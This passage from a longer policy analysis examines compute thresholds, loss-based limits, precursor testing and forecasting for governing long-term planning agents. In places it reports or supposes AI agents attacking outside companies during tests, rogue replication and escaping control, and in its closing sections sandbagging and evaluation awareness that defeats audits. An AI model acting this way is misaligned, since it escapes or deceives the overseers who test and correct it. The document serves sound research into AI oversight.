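*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that someone who ran a model like GPT-4 with 100,000 times as much compute probably couldn't make good use of most of it, because getting past each plateau takes substantial research. But a model trained to reason at length can use far more compute when it runs, and this may let a model below a threshold perform like one above it.

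Why not set a limit on running compute too? Osogami gives four reasons why this would be insufficient:

1. Nobody has well-established rules for how much capability it buys. The effect depends on the model, the method of search and the difficulty of the task.
2. Several people can run the same agent at once, perhaps without knowing of each other, and only one copy has to find a dangerous solution.
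3. It is unclear where one run ends, since an agent can store its results and another can pick them up later.
4. An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one step what used to take a long search. Its later reasoning then looks cheap.

The second and third problems are no longer hypothetical, because about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents pooled their findings on a message board. Running 1,200 copies of a model takes no more training compute than running one, so a limit on training compute applies equally to a lone agent and a coordinated group.

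Osogami also points out that any compute limit rests on the assumption that a small increase in compute brings a small increase in danger, whatever else the developer does. On that assumption, if experience shows that models trained with up to 10^24 operations are very safe, a regulator might allow slightly more, say 10^25. This was reasonable when models differed mostly in size. But with efficiency improving sixfold a year, 15 months of better methods alone are equivalent to that tenfold increase in compute.

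### The legal thresholds and Anthropic's disclosure

Existing laws use training compute to decide which models or developers have extra duties. None of the thresholds in the table bans building a model.

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers now |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Nothing, since President Trump revoked the order. It had required developers to report to the government. |
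| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Duties to publish safety information about new models and report serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. |

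New York and Illinois have passed laws on the same broad pattern, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The thresholds looked high when legislators chose them. But in December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that were the most capable of their time, took less than 10^26 operations to train. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that many of the models used considerably less than that, and that someone clarified on Twitter that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

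Vladimir Nesov, another commenter on that post, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the threshold. If so, the models below it include Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during a test.

SB 53 applies to a developer once it has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, so Anthropic may still be subject to it. But the duty to publish information about a new model covers only models above that threshold, which excludes most of the year's Claude models. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them, though Anthropic gave only an upper bound on their training compute. If a law banned long-term planning agents trained with more than 10^26 operations, a developer could still lawfully build a long-term planning agent with the resources used for most of these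 models.

Outsiders had not known this before the disclosure. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, and afterward worked through what a figure four times lower would imply. The unit is also ambiguous, because chips can calculate with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers and usually perform about twice as many 8-bit operations in the same time. Two runs on the same chips for the same number of days can therefore differ twofold in operations.

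The disclosure makes a compute limit less useful, but not useless. In Nesov's example, training a model as capable as Fable 5.0 first took 3 × 10^26 operations, and new methods then made training three times as efficient. A developer would still need 10^26 operations to match it. The regulator has to lower the limit as methods improve, and has to learn about the improvements in time to do so.

backslashN draws a more worrying conclusion about international agreements. Some plans for slowing AI rely on inspectors watching every computing cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. The less compute such a model needs, the more clusters they have to watch, and the easier it is to hide one.

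Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, who proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers base shared limits on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building its successors. This may be a better guide to danger than compute, but much of it requires the model to exist, so it can't replace an estimate made beforehand.

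California may soon use compute in another way. A report that Governor Gavin Newsom released in November proposes emergency shutdown powers, independent testing throughout development, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. None of these proposals is law yet. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the 2024 *Science* article, among the experts who advised on the report. Wiblin explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state would limit how much computing power a company can devote to having AI do AI research. A cap on a company's total would avoid Osogami's third problem, because nobody would have to decide where one run ends, but inspectors would still have to decide which of the company's computing counts as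 AI research.

### A forecast that went wrong

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the best-known attempt to estimate the compute needed for a capability that no AI system had yet shown. To forecast when AI would match human intelligence, Cotra estimated how much compute that would take and when developers would have that much.

For the first part, Cotra used several reference points from biology, called anchors. One was the amount of computation the human brain performs. A model of similar ability might need a similar amount to run, and from this Cotra could estimate how much computation it would take to train. Other anchors were the computation a brain performs while a child grows up and the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution. The largest estimate was more than ten billion times the smallest. Cotra gave each a weight and combined them into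 one probability distribution.

Some of the anchors also accounted for how long a model must act before it learns whether it did well. If feedback comes once a year instead of once a second, and the model needs equally many examples, training takes about 30 million times as much compute. Training a ten-year planner this way would take far more compute than developers have. But they have avoided much of this compute by training models on text first and then on tasks with quick feedback. The resulting agents can do work that takes a person a day. Nobody knows how well this approach will work for plans that last years.

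For the second part, Cotra extended the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency to produce a forecast centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* regards this forecast as no longer plausible. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, and the main error was in algorithmic efficiency. Cotra expected it to grow by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI later estimated about 200%, a threefold gain each year.

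Cotra relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition programs, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for a goal that nobody has reached, but progress turned out to be faster. Matching the image recognition of 2012 had become easy, with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced models still had many. Cotra warned in the report that algorithmic progress was the part of the model that had received the least research.

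Over ten years, growth of 30% a year makes training about 14 times as efficient, while tripling every year makes it about 59,000 times as efficient. Suppose a regulator in 2020 had correctly found that a dangerous agent would take 10^30 operations, set the limit there, and lowered it each year to match Cotra's rate. By 2026 the limit would be about 2 × 10^29. If efficiency had instead tripled every year, the agent would take only about 1.4 × 10^27 operations, so the limit would be about 150 times too high even though the original estimate was right.

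According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors themselves have held up well, given how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go. This judgement is subjective, and nobody can check an anchor until the capability appears. Cotra was also estimating when AI would match people's general abilities, and an agent might be able to escape human control before then, or only well after.

### Where to set the limit

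Defenders of compute thresholds usually describe them as an inexpensive first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that training compute tracks a model's capabilities and risks, though only roughly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) adds that it is relatively easy to measure. On this view, a threshold picks out the few models that deserve a closer look, and what happens to those models then depends on evaluations of their capabilities. If the threshold is somewhat too low, some harmless models undergo unnecessary tests, which is tolerable.

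For most AI systems this is a good defence. It works less well for long-term planning agents, because the second stage consists of the tests that Cohen and colleagues don't trust. If no later test can clear an agent, the filter's result is final, and mistakes in either direction do much more harm. A limit that is too high permits an agent that could escape, while one that is too low blocks useful agents for as long as it stands and encourages developers to look for ways round it that regulators find harder to see. Kaplan similarly warns that limits on pretraining could push developers toward more reinforcement learning and the alignment problems that come with it.

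An invented example shows how much a regulator's limit on computation depends on uncertainty. Suppose researchers' best guess is that an agent needs 10^30 operations to be able to escape, and that their uncertainty about the exponent follows a bell curve. The table shows the highest limit a regulator could set for a given chance that the true requirement is below that limit.

| Accepted chance that the limit is too high | Limit if the standard deviation is two powers of ten | Limit if it is one power of ten |
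|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7 × 10^27 | 5.2 × 10^28 |
| 1% | 2.2 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^27 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^26 |

With the greater uncertainty, a regulator who accepts a 1% chance of error has to set the limit below the compute Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, even though the best guess is more than 10,000 times higher. Halving the standard deviation raises the limit about 200-fold at the same risk, so better estimates would benefit developers as well as the public.

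We can use the same numbers to assess a higher limit. With the greater uncertainty, there is a 1.7% chance that the requirement lies between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Raising the limit from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore makes sense only if the harm from an escape would be less than about 60 times the benefit from the newly permitted agents. It is hard to see what benefit would be large enough if an escape could lead to human extinction.

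A low limit would restrict developers less under Cohen's proposal than as a general cap on AI, because the proposal covers only long-term planning agents. Developers could still train text predictors and short-horizon systems with as much compute as they liked. But the exemption depends on how well "long-term planning agent" is defined, and the language-model agents that companies now sell are near the boundary of that definition.

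### Research that would narrow the estimates

Measuring k properly would be the most direct improvement. Developers routinely train small versions of a model before the large one, so they have far more families of comparable models than the three that Ho and colleagues could use. Researchers could use those data to test whether efficiency grows faster at large scales and to estimate how much reinforcement learning contributes separately.

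Researchers also need estimates for particular capabilities. Ho and colleagues' scale averages over benchmarks, many of them in mathematics and reasoning, and an average could miss a sudden fall in the compute needed for hacking or self-copying. Researchers could find the model with the least training compute that passes each part of RepliBench, and repeat the search every few months with newer models, better tools and larger budgets for running them. This would show how fast the compute requirement is falling for abilities that already exist. For an ability no model has yet shown, researchers could still only extrapolate from these trends.

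Most of the records needed for these estimates are private. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how developers divide their compute between uses, how much AI research AI itself performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Such figures would have kept outsiders from overestimating the compute behind Claude, but they would not show how efficient each operation had become.

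That information is the most sensitive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers move faster. The concern is legitimate, since a public account of how to train a model with a sixth of the compute would lower the requirement for everyone. A regulator could receive the details in confidence and publish only the revised limit, but outside researchers could not then check whether the limit was low enough.

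## Predicting an agent's capabilities before it is trained

A regulator who knows how much compute a planned agent's training will take still has to work out what the agent will be able to do. Before training begins, all the evidence comes from the developer's small trial models, earlier models already in use, and trends across them. Most of today's agents start out as text predictors, so forecasters usually estimate how well the new model will predict text, then use that to estimate what it will be able to do. Developers can make the first estimate fairly well, but nobody has a reliable way to infer from it whether the model will have a particular ability, such as breaking into a server.

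### From resources to loss

Developers measure this skill by pretraining loss. They show the model text that it has not seen, and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then over N tokens

loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N.

Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

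As long as the training method stays the same, loss falls with training compute C along a smooth curve,

loss = E + A × C^(−α),

where A and α depend on the method, and E is a floor set by the part of the text that no model could predict. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and a developer's trial models reach losses of 0.900, 0.840 and 0.789 at 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 operations. The part above the floor shrinks by 15% with each tenfold increase in compute, so the developer can expect 0.746 at 10^25 and 0.709 at 10^26 before paying for either run. Each tenfold increase also brings a smaller improvement than the last.

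The curve can't be used to predict what happens when the method changes, as it did at OpenAI in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. Extending the old trend from a loss of about 0.9 at the end of 2025 gives about 0.88 by November 2026, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released by then, had a loss of 0.761.

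OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a similar account and criticises METR, which published Cotra and Denain's analysis, for leaving it out. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the results of two years of ordinary research then arrived all at once. The 13 losses fit this explanation, but they also fit one in which AI is doing much of the research. The fast rate may not last if gw is right, because the backlog will run out, but it could rise further if AI is doing much of the research.

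OpenAI's staff were probably less surprised than outsiders, since a developer can try a new method on small models and fit a new curve. A regulator would have to ask for those trial results. Released models also lag behind internal ones. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese account of the figures Anthropic released in December, reports that Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238 in August. That is almost the same as the 0.237 of Claude Fable 5.2, which was still Anthropic's strongest released model in December.

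### From loss to abilities

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI published its models' losses on code from its own codebase. There, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matched them with the abilities that had appeared as the losses fell.

| Loss | Abilities |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative skill in hacking and mathematics |
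| About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | Unknown |

Pachocki filled in the upper rows afterwards, and writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would come at which loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, quotes a stronger reaction from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that not one person on Earth had predicted it. For the last row, Pachocki expects further transformative abilities but does not know what they will be, and says OpenAI may not be testing for them.

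It is easier to predict when models will reach this window. OpenAI's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 rate of improvement, its successors would enter the window in about two and a half months and leave it in about four. At the earlier rate, reaching it would take between 17 and 28 months. A regulator could therefore estimate, with a wide margin of error, when the next set of abilities will appear, but not what they will be.

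Abilities are hard to predict from a loss partly because many tasks require a long chain of steps. If a task has 50 steps and any mistake causes failure, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task in 0.5% of attempts. At 95% per step it succeeds in 8% of attempts, and at 99% in 61%. Steady improvement on the steps therefore looks like a sudden new ability when testers measure only whether the agent completes the task. If testers knew the steps, they could measure each one and see the ability developing. But nobody knows in advance the steps needed to prove an unsolved theorem, or has a complete list of those needed to escape human control.

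Capabilities are also harder to predict because the loss floor is unknown. A fall in loss from 0.75 to 0.70 removes a fifth of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.5, but half of it if the floor is 0.65. Pachocki expects that as models approach the floor, progress in loss will appear to slow while each small gain brings a larger leap in ability. A regulator watching the loss might therefore relax when small gains matter most.

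### Anthropic's reply

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Kaplan, answering for Anthropic on 4 December, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not account for reinforcement learning. Four OpenAI models show the problem most clearly. The losses below are OpenAI's, and the capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

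| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 predict text about equally well, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its public version of the index since reasoning models appeared, so the gap equals more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. As 机器之心 points out, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

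Over a longer period, too, a forecaster who watched only the loss would have missed a large increase in capabilities. thezvi notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's time horizon rose about ninetyfold over those years, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, using Understanding AI's figure for GPT-5.2.

OpenAI had already conceded much of this. Pachocki describes the pretrained model as holding latent abilities that developers later draw out, and says that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss. The disagreement is over how much a limit should depend on the pretrained model. Kaplan's objection is particularly serious for long-term planning agents. A company could turn one pretrained network into both a text predictor of the kind Cohen would exempt and an agent rewarded for results over several years.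 Both would have the same pretraining loss, because the company measured it before the two diverged.

Loss is attractive mainly because developers can measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, when the network is a text predictor and not yet an agent. It is one of the few measurements anyone can make on the actual network without running the agent that worries Cohen and colleagues.

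Anthropic's figures suggest that loss tracks capability fairly well over short distances, within one company and one style of training. Between June and November, the loss of its best models fell from 0.250 for Fable 5 to 0.225 for an unreleased model, while the capability score rose from 169.9 to 186.3. A straight line between those two results comes within 3.5 points of the score of each of the five models in between. The line uses the final result, so it is not a forecast, but the fit is much better than for OpenAI's four models. The gain in score per unit of loss clearly varied several-fold, although rounding makes the exact ratios unreliable. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 4.7 points for a fall in loss of 0.002, while from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 it rose 2 points for a fall of 0.006. One internal model had both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5.

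Comparing companies is harder because they use different test texts and divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's 0.225, for example, can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.732. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text and reported 0.819, which is directly comparable to OpenAI's 0.732 because both companies use the same tokens. A regulator would need every developer to run a similar test, on a text that none of them had trained on.

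Kaplan also expects developers to game a limit based on loss. They could make a model's loss look worse by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, or by adding other objectives, without weakening the finished product. This would cost almost nothing because customers don't pay for low loss. By contrast, a developer could only score worse on a test of the finished model's abilities by selling a worse product or lying.

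Kaplan also does not accept that holding back pretraining makes agents safer. In Anthropic's automated audits of four models from the same generation, misconduct scores fell as the pretrained network grew stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, since Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested. Pachocki predicts that evaluation awareness will keep rising as loss falls, while current auditing methods get worse. If that's right, conduct in audits may be improving partly because models are better at recognising them, and a regulator would learn little about how a planned agent will behave by extrapolating the trend.

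### Warning from weaker abilities

Developers can watch for a precursor to a dangerous capability, meaning a weaker ability that they expect to appear first, instead of predicting the capability from general measures. For example, an agent might be able to rent computers and copy software onto them before it can keep copies of itself running where nobody can reach them. As long as developers find no precursor in their tests, they assume that the next increase in scale is safe.

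Barnett and Thiergart object that this assumes a measurable precursor exists and that testers will detect it before the dangerous capability arrives. They distinguish three cases. In the intended case, a test finds the precursor early enough for the developer to add safeguards. In the second, the precursor comes first, but the dangerous capability follows before the next scheduled test. In the worst case, both appear together and there is no warning. This could happen if a third factor produced both, such as a better training method or a better way of eliciting what the model can already do.

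How often the middle case occurs depends on the interval between tests. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 24-fold, and the time between tests is

log 4 / log 24 ≈ 0.44 years,

or a little over five months. If growth on a logarithmic scale doubles, effective compute rises 24 × 24 = 576-fold a year, and the interval falls to 2.6 months. Such a doubling is not far-fetched, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

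If a developer tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and the dangerous capability needs twice the effective compute of its precursor, a test will fall between the two only half the time. A fourfold gap guarantees a test between them, but that test may come just before the dangerous capability appears. To be sure of six months' warning, the developer needs a gap of four times the factor by which effective compute grows in six months.

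| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time between tests | Gap needed for six months' warning |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 9.3 months | 10-fold |
| 24-fold | 5.2 months | 20-fold |
| 576-fold | 2.6 months | 96-fold |

The top row shows the case where training compute stays fixed and only efficiency improves. Testing more often helps, but the size of the gap between the two abilities limits how much. Even with continuous tests, a developer whose effective compute grows 576-fold a year would need a 24-fold gap to get six months of warning. Nobody has measured these gaps for the capabilities that matter most, and a developer can't measure one until both abilities have appeared.

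Effective compute is an estimate, so a developer might prefer to test whenever loss falls by a set amount. If that amount were 0.02, OpenAI would have tested about every 11 months at its old rate and every seven weeks at its new one. But the moves from GPT-4o to o1 and then to o3 would not have triggered any tests, even though o3 could do far more than GPT-4o.

Predicting a dangerous skill before training matters less when the risk is misuse, because testers can still find the skill after training and the developer can decide not to release the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testing after training is too late for an agent with bad aims, since training it or using it inside the company might be enough to lose control of it. The ability to carry out a month-long plan is an obvious precursor of the ability to carry out one that takes years, but an agent with bad aims that can carry out a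 month-long plan may also be able to hide this by failing the test on purpose.

### If-then commitments

Many developers' safety policies consist of promises of the form "if a model can do X, then Y must be in place". X might be the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and Y might be a filter on the model's answers and security to prevent theft of its weights. Karnofsky's tripwires work this way. One advantage, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is that people who disagree about how fast AI will progress can sign the same promise, because Y isn't required until a model can do X. Open Philanthropy also notes that such promises depend on accurate evaluations, and it thinks capability evaluations are not on track to support them.

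Even an accurate evaluation must come early enough for the developer to put the promised safeguards in place before the danger arrives. If better security takes a year and a precursor capability gives five months' notice, the developer must either pause for seven months or start work before the condition in its promise is met. The promise gives a company racing its competitors no reason to start early, unless it also applies to capabilities the company expects but has not yet observed.

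Anthropic's policy does cover predicted capabilities in one case. Its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress applies whether the company observes the speed-up or only expects it. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Ajeya Cotra of METR, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its sale of shares that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

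A threshold based on expectations is an improvement because it can take effect before a precursor appears. But the company makes the forecast, and a company that wanted to continue could forecast slower progress. Outsiders could hardly have checked Anthropic's forecast, because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's assessment. Still, the forecast is more believable because it went against Anthropic's commercial interest.

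At the end of November, Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next flagship model. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had caused it and that the company wanted stronger safeguards in place before training the next generation. Anthropic made this decision about a model that did not yet exist, as the 2024 proposal asks regulators to do. The delay is short by the measure used above. Six weeks corresponds to a factor of 1.4 in effective compute at 24-fold yearly growth and about 2 at 576-fold. The practical effect is smaller because smaller-scale research continued. Amodei would like the law to require a risk assessment before each new training run, as well as before internal use and release.

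Kaplan suggests that a developer could also gain time by waiting some days after training a new model before using it for AI research, so that evaluators could examine it before it helped to build its successor. The delay would stop an untested model from shortening the next gap between a precursor and the dangerous capability, though it wouldn't lengthen the gap itself.

### How good the forecasts have been

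In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The public and superforecasters, people with a strong record on other questions, underestimated it the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that in July. Todd had been more bullish than most, but he still predicted that models would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

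The speed-up at Anthropic also surprised people in the field. thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a factor of about 2, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

These misses all come from a single stretch of fast progress, so they are closer to one large surprise than to many independent ones, and they don't prove that forecasts will always be too low. Naam argues that popular forecasts have been too high for real work. The length of task that models could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than was implied by either AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid takeoff, or extrapolations of METR's chart. Both findings can be true, because Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks and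 revenue, while Naam looked at messy everyday tasks. Escaping human control would also be a messy task, which is somewhat reassuring. But a regulator who wants a cautious limit should worry more about forecasts that are too low, and benchmark forecasts have been too low by a wide margin.

Trends also differ between abilities. Epoch AI checked whether progress on four measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and found that it did on three. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such conditions. If so, a forecaster would need to know what developers plan to train for, and an average trend could badly understate an ability that they have just started to reward.

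Even after a trend has changed, people may disagree about what the change means. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, each only once. Anthropic's doubling might therefore have come from the same shift to reinforcement learning on reasoning, a year after OpenAI's, rather than from AI agents doing research. A single doubling would halve the interval between tests once, but the interval will keep shrinking if AI progress is continually speeding up AI research.

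### Where trends still work

Forecasts over a few months can still be useful when the margin is wide. In late 2025, METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and asked whether OpenAI's models might, six months later, be able to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", in which an agent acquires and defends the resources to run independently of people.

The model's time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, up from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and in line with the earlier trend. METR resampled its data many times and calculated the model's horizon and the past growth rate from each sample. It then projected each sample forward, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had had an equally capable model for some time before release. METR used the 97.5th percentile of these projections, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Other reasonable versions of the calculation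 gave less than 20 hours. METR judged that both dangerous capabilities would require a considerably longer horizon, partly because agents did worse in real settings than on its tasks, and concluded that further development posed a low risk.

METR's conclusion held only if the trend did, and METR could not rule out a break caused by an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in compute. OpenAI's loss began to fall seven times faster in February 2026, within the six months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March, had an estimated horizon of at least 16 hours. This was not strictly a miss, since the projection covered OpenAI's models and METR had since enlarged its set of tasks. The main conclusion also seems to have held. METR later estimated a doubling in the pace of progress for Anthropic, far below a tenfold speed-up of researchers, though the two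 measures are not the same. The conclusion could hold despite a change in the trend because METR had left a wide margin between the projection and the level it considered dangerous.

By late 2026, much of that margin was gone. METR could no longer measure the best models' time horizons precisely, and agents had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. The same method would now project horizons of weeks, and METR would have to specify what length is too long.

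The method also relies on each new model being much like the last. METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an incremental improvement partly because OpenAI had not changed its design or training incentives in ways that mattered for these risks. A company's first agent trained on rewards spread over several years would not meet that condition, even if it took little compute to train, and there would be no earlier agents of its kind from which to draw a trend. A developer could create a trend by training and testing a series of small agents, each slightly more capable than the last. That would show how planning ability grows with scale among agents too weak to be dangerous. But the forecast would still have to extend past the point where agents can recognise the tests, and an agent past that point might choose which results to give.
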